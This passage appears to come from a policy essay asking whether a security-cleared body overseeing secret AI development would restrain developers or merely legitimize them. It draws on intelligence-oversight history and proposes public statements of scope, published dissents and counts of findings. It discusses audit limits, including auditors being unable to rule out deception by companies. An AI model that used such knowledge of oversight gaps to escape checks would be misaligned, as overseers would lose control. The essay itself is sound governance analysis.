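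Defenders of secret oversight emphasize that an official who must explain an operation to skeptical legislators may decide not to propose it. The legal scholar Brian Feinstein argues in *Congress in the Administrative State* that congressional oversight significantly affects how agencies behave. But most agencies face public hearings, so his finding may not apply to closed hearings.

Nedal and Schramm tested the idea on covert American attempts to change foreign governments. They collected about 1.8 million speeches from the floor of Congress between 1945 and 1991, used a statistical model to estimate what share concerned intelligence oversight each year, and compared this with known operations from 1947 to 1989. The estimated probability of starting an operation against a given country was less than a third as high when congressional attention to oversight was at its 90th percentile as when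 it was at its 10th. Whether the President's opponents controlled Congress made no statistically significant difference.

This is good evidence that Congress can restrain secret activity without passing a law, and it covers years without scandals as well as years with them. But Nedal and Schramm measured public speeches, not confidential briefings, and other things changed in those years too.

Their account of Angola's civil war suggests why the difference matters. A 1974 law required the administration to tell six congressional committees about covert operations. Henry Kissinger, the Secretary of State, said in February 1975 that the administration would authorize no more until it had sorted this out. When it helped Angolan factions, Colby preferred to send money instead of weapons, to "keep Congress off our backs". That September, Kissinger objected that Congress already knew about the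 aid. Colby replied that it knew "confidentially", and predicted an uproar "if this was exposed".

So the duty to inform deterred officials, but largely because one of the many people they told might make the operation public. A security-cleared AI oversight body that never leaked and had no right to publish would lack much of this deterrent effect. Giving it the right to publish would be a better way to restore the deterrent than hoping for leaks.

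### Patrols, alarms and scandals

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two ways for Congress to oversee agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators look for problems themselves by reading documents, commissioning studies, observing work in the field and holding hearings. In "fire alarm" oversight, they set up rules that help citizens and interest groups monitor agencies and raise complaints. Patrols take considerable time and effort, so a Congress that holds few hearings may be relying on alarms.

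According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, Congress creates alarms by giving people access to information, letting them challenge decisions in court and making it easier for them to organize. Secrecy undermines all three. Most people whose phone records the NSA collected didn't know about it, so they couldn't complain to their senator as a business that loses a permit can. For a purely internal AI model, the remaining alarms are mostly leaks, protected whistleblowers and accidents that reach outsiders, such as the attack on Hugging Face. Secret oversight therefore has to rely on patrols, which offer legislators little political reward.

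Even inspections that look like patrols often begin with an alarm. In *Plots, murders, and money*, Cayford, Pieters and Hijzen (2018) studied documents that American and British overseers made public, mostly from 2006 to 2016. They found only two evaluations of whether a particular surveillance system worked. One was the privacy board's review after Snowden's leak. The other was an audit of TRAILBLAZER, an NSA system for collecting and processing data. That audit followed a 2002 complaint to a Defense Department hotline that the agency had wasted money and passed over a better system, and the auditors largely agreed. Overseers may have done other evaluations in secret, but the hotline case shows that an alarm can work inside a classified program if employees have a way to report problems.

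The political scientist Loch Johnson describes a cycle in which a shock, such as a scandal or an intelligence failure, leads Congress to act. According to a Lawfare review of his book *Spy Watching*, a short, well-publicized investigation comes next, followed by a period of intense patrolling to prevent a repeat. The patrolling then fades until the next shock. After Snowden's leak, Johnson said in the University of Georgia's *Congressional oversight* that "it really takes a shock in the intelligence system" to get members' full attention.

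The early history fits this well. Members of Congress introduced about 400 bills to improve intelligence oversight between 1947 and 1974, and all of them failed, according to The Nation's *How the Powerful Derail Accountability*. Senator John Stennis, one of the few legislators trusted with the CIA's secrets, advised colleagues to "shut your eyes some". After the *New York Times* exposed the agency's domestic spying, the Senate authorized an investigation after only two hours of debate. Nedal and Schramm's count of speeches shows that attention peaked in 1975, fell around 1980 and peaked again during the Iran–Contra scandal in 1987, although the permanent committees existed throughout the later years.

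An AI oversight body created after a scandal would probably be most active in its first year or two. Developers could replace their models several times before the next scandal, so a body that had become less active might know little about the models in use.

### Goldsmith's case for the checks

*Power and Constraint* (Goldsmith 2012) makes the strongest case that secret power faced real checks after 2001. Jack Goldsmith, who had run the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel under President Bush, argues that committees, government lawyers, courts and the press imposed thousands of barely visible constraints, which made the presidency more accountable than ever before, as well as more powerful.

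*Power and Constraint* (2012), the Federation of American Scientists' review of Goldsmith's book, explains that Goldsmith relies heavily on the CIA inspector general's investigation of interrogations. He argues that no CIA program had ever faced so much critical scrutiny, and that the agency changed fundamentally as a result. Everyone he interviewed, from officials to human rights activists, thought their own side was losing. Goldsmith called this "a harmonious system of mutual frustration" and took it as a sign of health.

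Another review, Publishers Weekly's *Power and Constraint*, describes these forces as working to "constrain and legitimize" presidential power. Goldsmith uses the constraints to explain why Obama kept many of Bush's counterterrorism policies. By the time Obama took office, courts and Congress had made real changes to some of them, and those changes legitimized the policies by making them easier for a new President to accept.

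Goldsmith is right that looking only at the intelligence committees understates how much resistance the government met. The inspector general's review and the Justice Department officials' threat to resign both changed secret programs in 2004, before most of the public knew about them. But courts and activists got much of their information from press reports, so the record of the whole system is weak evidence that a cleared body would be effective on its own. *An Insufficiently Accountable Presidency*, a critique of the book, also objects that senior officials escaped consequences for torture and for secretly transferring prisoners. Oversight can stop abuse without punishing anyone, but officials who expect no punishment have less reason to avoid further abuse.

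Goldsmith has since documented how easily a President can weaken one of these constraints. In Executive Functions' *Inspectors General in Trump 2.0*, he counts around 20 inspectors general whom President Trump fired or removed, and faults the Senate for confirming eight replacements, most of them with ties to the administration. At the Pentagon, an acting inspector general completed a report very critical of Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth after the Senate Armed Services Committee's leaders from both parties asked for one. The new inspector general later froze a staff proposal to evaluate strikes on suspected smuggling boats. Inspectors general evidently do better with visible support from Congress, which is harder to give when the subject is secret.

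### Does oversight reassure the public?

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment in July 2013, weeks after Snowden's leak. In the Pew Research Center's *Government Surveillance* (2013), interviewers asked 2,002 American adults whether they would favor a government program to collect communications data, changing the wording at random. Adding "with court approval" raised support by 12 points, and calling the program part of anti-terrorism efforts raised it by nine.

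That 12-point rise is almost entirely legitimation, because the question did not say what the court had examined or changed. People may still have answered sensibly, since a program with court approval is on average more likely to be lawful. But the mention of court approval would have been just as accurate, and presumably just as reassuring, while the NSA was misinforming the court. Even the most favorable description, which mentioned the court and terrorism and left out the content of messages, drew only 41 percent support. The experiment tested a court, and a committee that only hears briefings might reassure people less.

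Overseers probably have little effect on public trust unless someone mentions them. *2023-2024 Survey of Public Attitudes on US Intelligence*, by Slick, Nguyen and Busby, asked Americans in 2024 which institution was primarily responsible for monitoring the intelligence agencies. Only 22 percent chose Congress and 13 percent the courts, while 21 percent chose the agencies' own directors. Fewer than half thought the agencies effectively respected Americans' privacy, despite decades of congressional oversight.

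*Trust without knowledge* (Hiscoke, Ward and Lomas, 2025) surveyed 2,068 adults in Britain and found that nearly 60 percent had a fair amount or a great deal of trust in the intelligence agencies. For each agency, at most 13 percent claimed to know in depth what it did. People who knew more about the agencies' powers tended to trust them more, but the survey cannot show whether the knowledge caused the trust. Trust also seems to have recovered from any damage Snowden's leak did. Public trust is therefore a poor guide to whether oversight works.

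### Would a cleared AI body make things worse?

The argument that secret oversight would legitimize secret AI development has four premises: people would find the oversight body reassuring, the body would change little, the reassurance would reduce pressure for stronger rules, and that pressure would otherwise have led to something better.

The Pew experiment offers moderate support for the idea that people would be reassured, at least when officials or companies mentioned the oversight body. Its effect on legislators outside the body may matter more, since they could tell themselves that better-informed colleagues were handling the problem.

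How much difference the body would make depends mostly on its design. The record of the Gang of Eight suggests that it would rarely stop anything important if it relied on company briefings and could only object in private. With its own inspectors and the power to impose conditions, it would resemble the British commissioner, who acted within weeks of learning about MI5's failures.

Oversight that meets every legal requirement could still legitimize a secret program without checking it. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of audits of DNA-analysis software, uses the term "audit washing" for a weak audit that lends credibility to an inadequate system. It cites research on a New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools. That research found that an audit could satisfy the law and still assess bias incompletely.

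There is less evidence that reassurance weakens the pressure for stronger rules. Senators did use their committee's knowledge in 2012 to argue against further disclosure about surveillance. But secret knowledge can also make people better critics. Senator Ron Wyden knew what to warn the public about because of his access, and Senator Mark Warner asked for a statute on AI reviews after the NSA's director briefed him on Mythos.

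The weakest premise in the argument that secret oversight legitimizes secret development is that something better would happen without it. A developer can already use a secret model internally without asking the public, and blocking a cleared body would not change that. Without such a body, there may be no outside scrutiny at all, or only auditors whom the companies hire. The CIA needed Congress to keep funding it, but a private developer has less need for the legitimacy an overseer could provide, except to head off new laws.

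A rough calculation shows how much that exception matters. Suppose Congress has a 30 percent chance of passing a strong law if there is no cleared body, and the law would prevent 80 percent of serious problems. The expected share prevented is 24 percent. If creating a body cuts the chance of the law to 20 percent, the law's expected contribution falls to 16 percent. A body that matters only when no law passes would then have to prevent 10 percent of serious problems in those cases to make up the difference. If creating the body cut the chance of the law to 5 percent, it would have to prevent about 21 percent.

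These numbers are invented, but they suggest that even a fairly weak body is worth having unless it seriously reduces the chance of a stronger law. Congress could limit that danger by giving the body an expiry date, so that legislators would have to debate its record before renewing it.

### Making false reassurance harder

The most useful safeguard is a public statement of what the overseers did not examine. Evaluators often omit this kind of context. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports on advanced AI models from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive). The reports averaged 1.25 for explaining what the evaluators tested, but only 0.35 for describing the evaluators' access and resources, and 0.15 for explaining who had chosen and paid them.

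A cleared AI body could fill these gaps without revealing how a model works. It might announce that in March it tested four of a company's 11 internal models, did not see their training data, and relied on the company for the list of models. Nobody could honestly present that statement as approval of everything the company was doing.

The overseers' statement should also include how confident they are and when their conclusions expire. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them, and only at the highest can they rule out significant deception. Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels not yet feasible, so for now an honest oversight body would have to admit that a company might have deceived it. *Frontier AI Auditing* also proposes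 that findings lapse automatically when their assumptions no longer hold, such as after a major change to a model.

Members who disagree need the right to say so publicly. Rockefeller's protest about the wiretapping stayed in a sealed envelope for more than two years, while the White House could count him among the legislators it had briefed. A dissenting member of an AI oversight body could publish a single sentence, such as "I do not think the company has shown that this model is under control", and keep the reasons classified. The developer would have little basis for claiming that this revealed its secrets.

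The body should also publish how many requests it refused, how many changes it demanded and how many of those changes the company made. Some Dutch refusals were only for missing paperwork, and overseers could inflate these numbers with similarly trivial objections, so the body should count serious safety findings separately from clerical ones. If the company rejects a serious finding, the public should learn of the rejection, even if the details have to wait.
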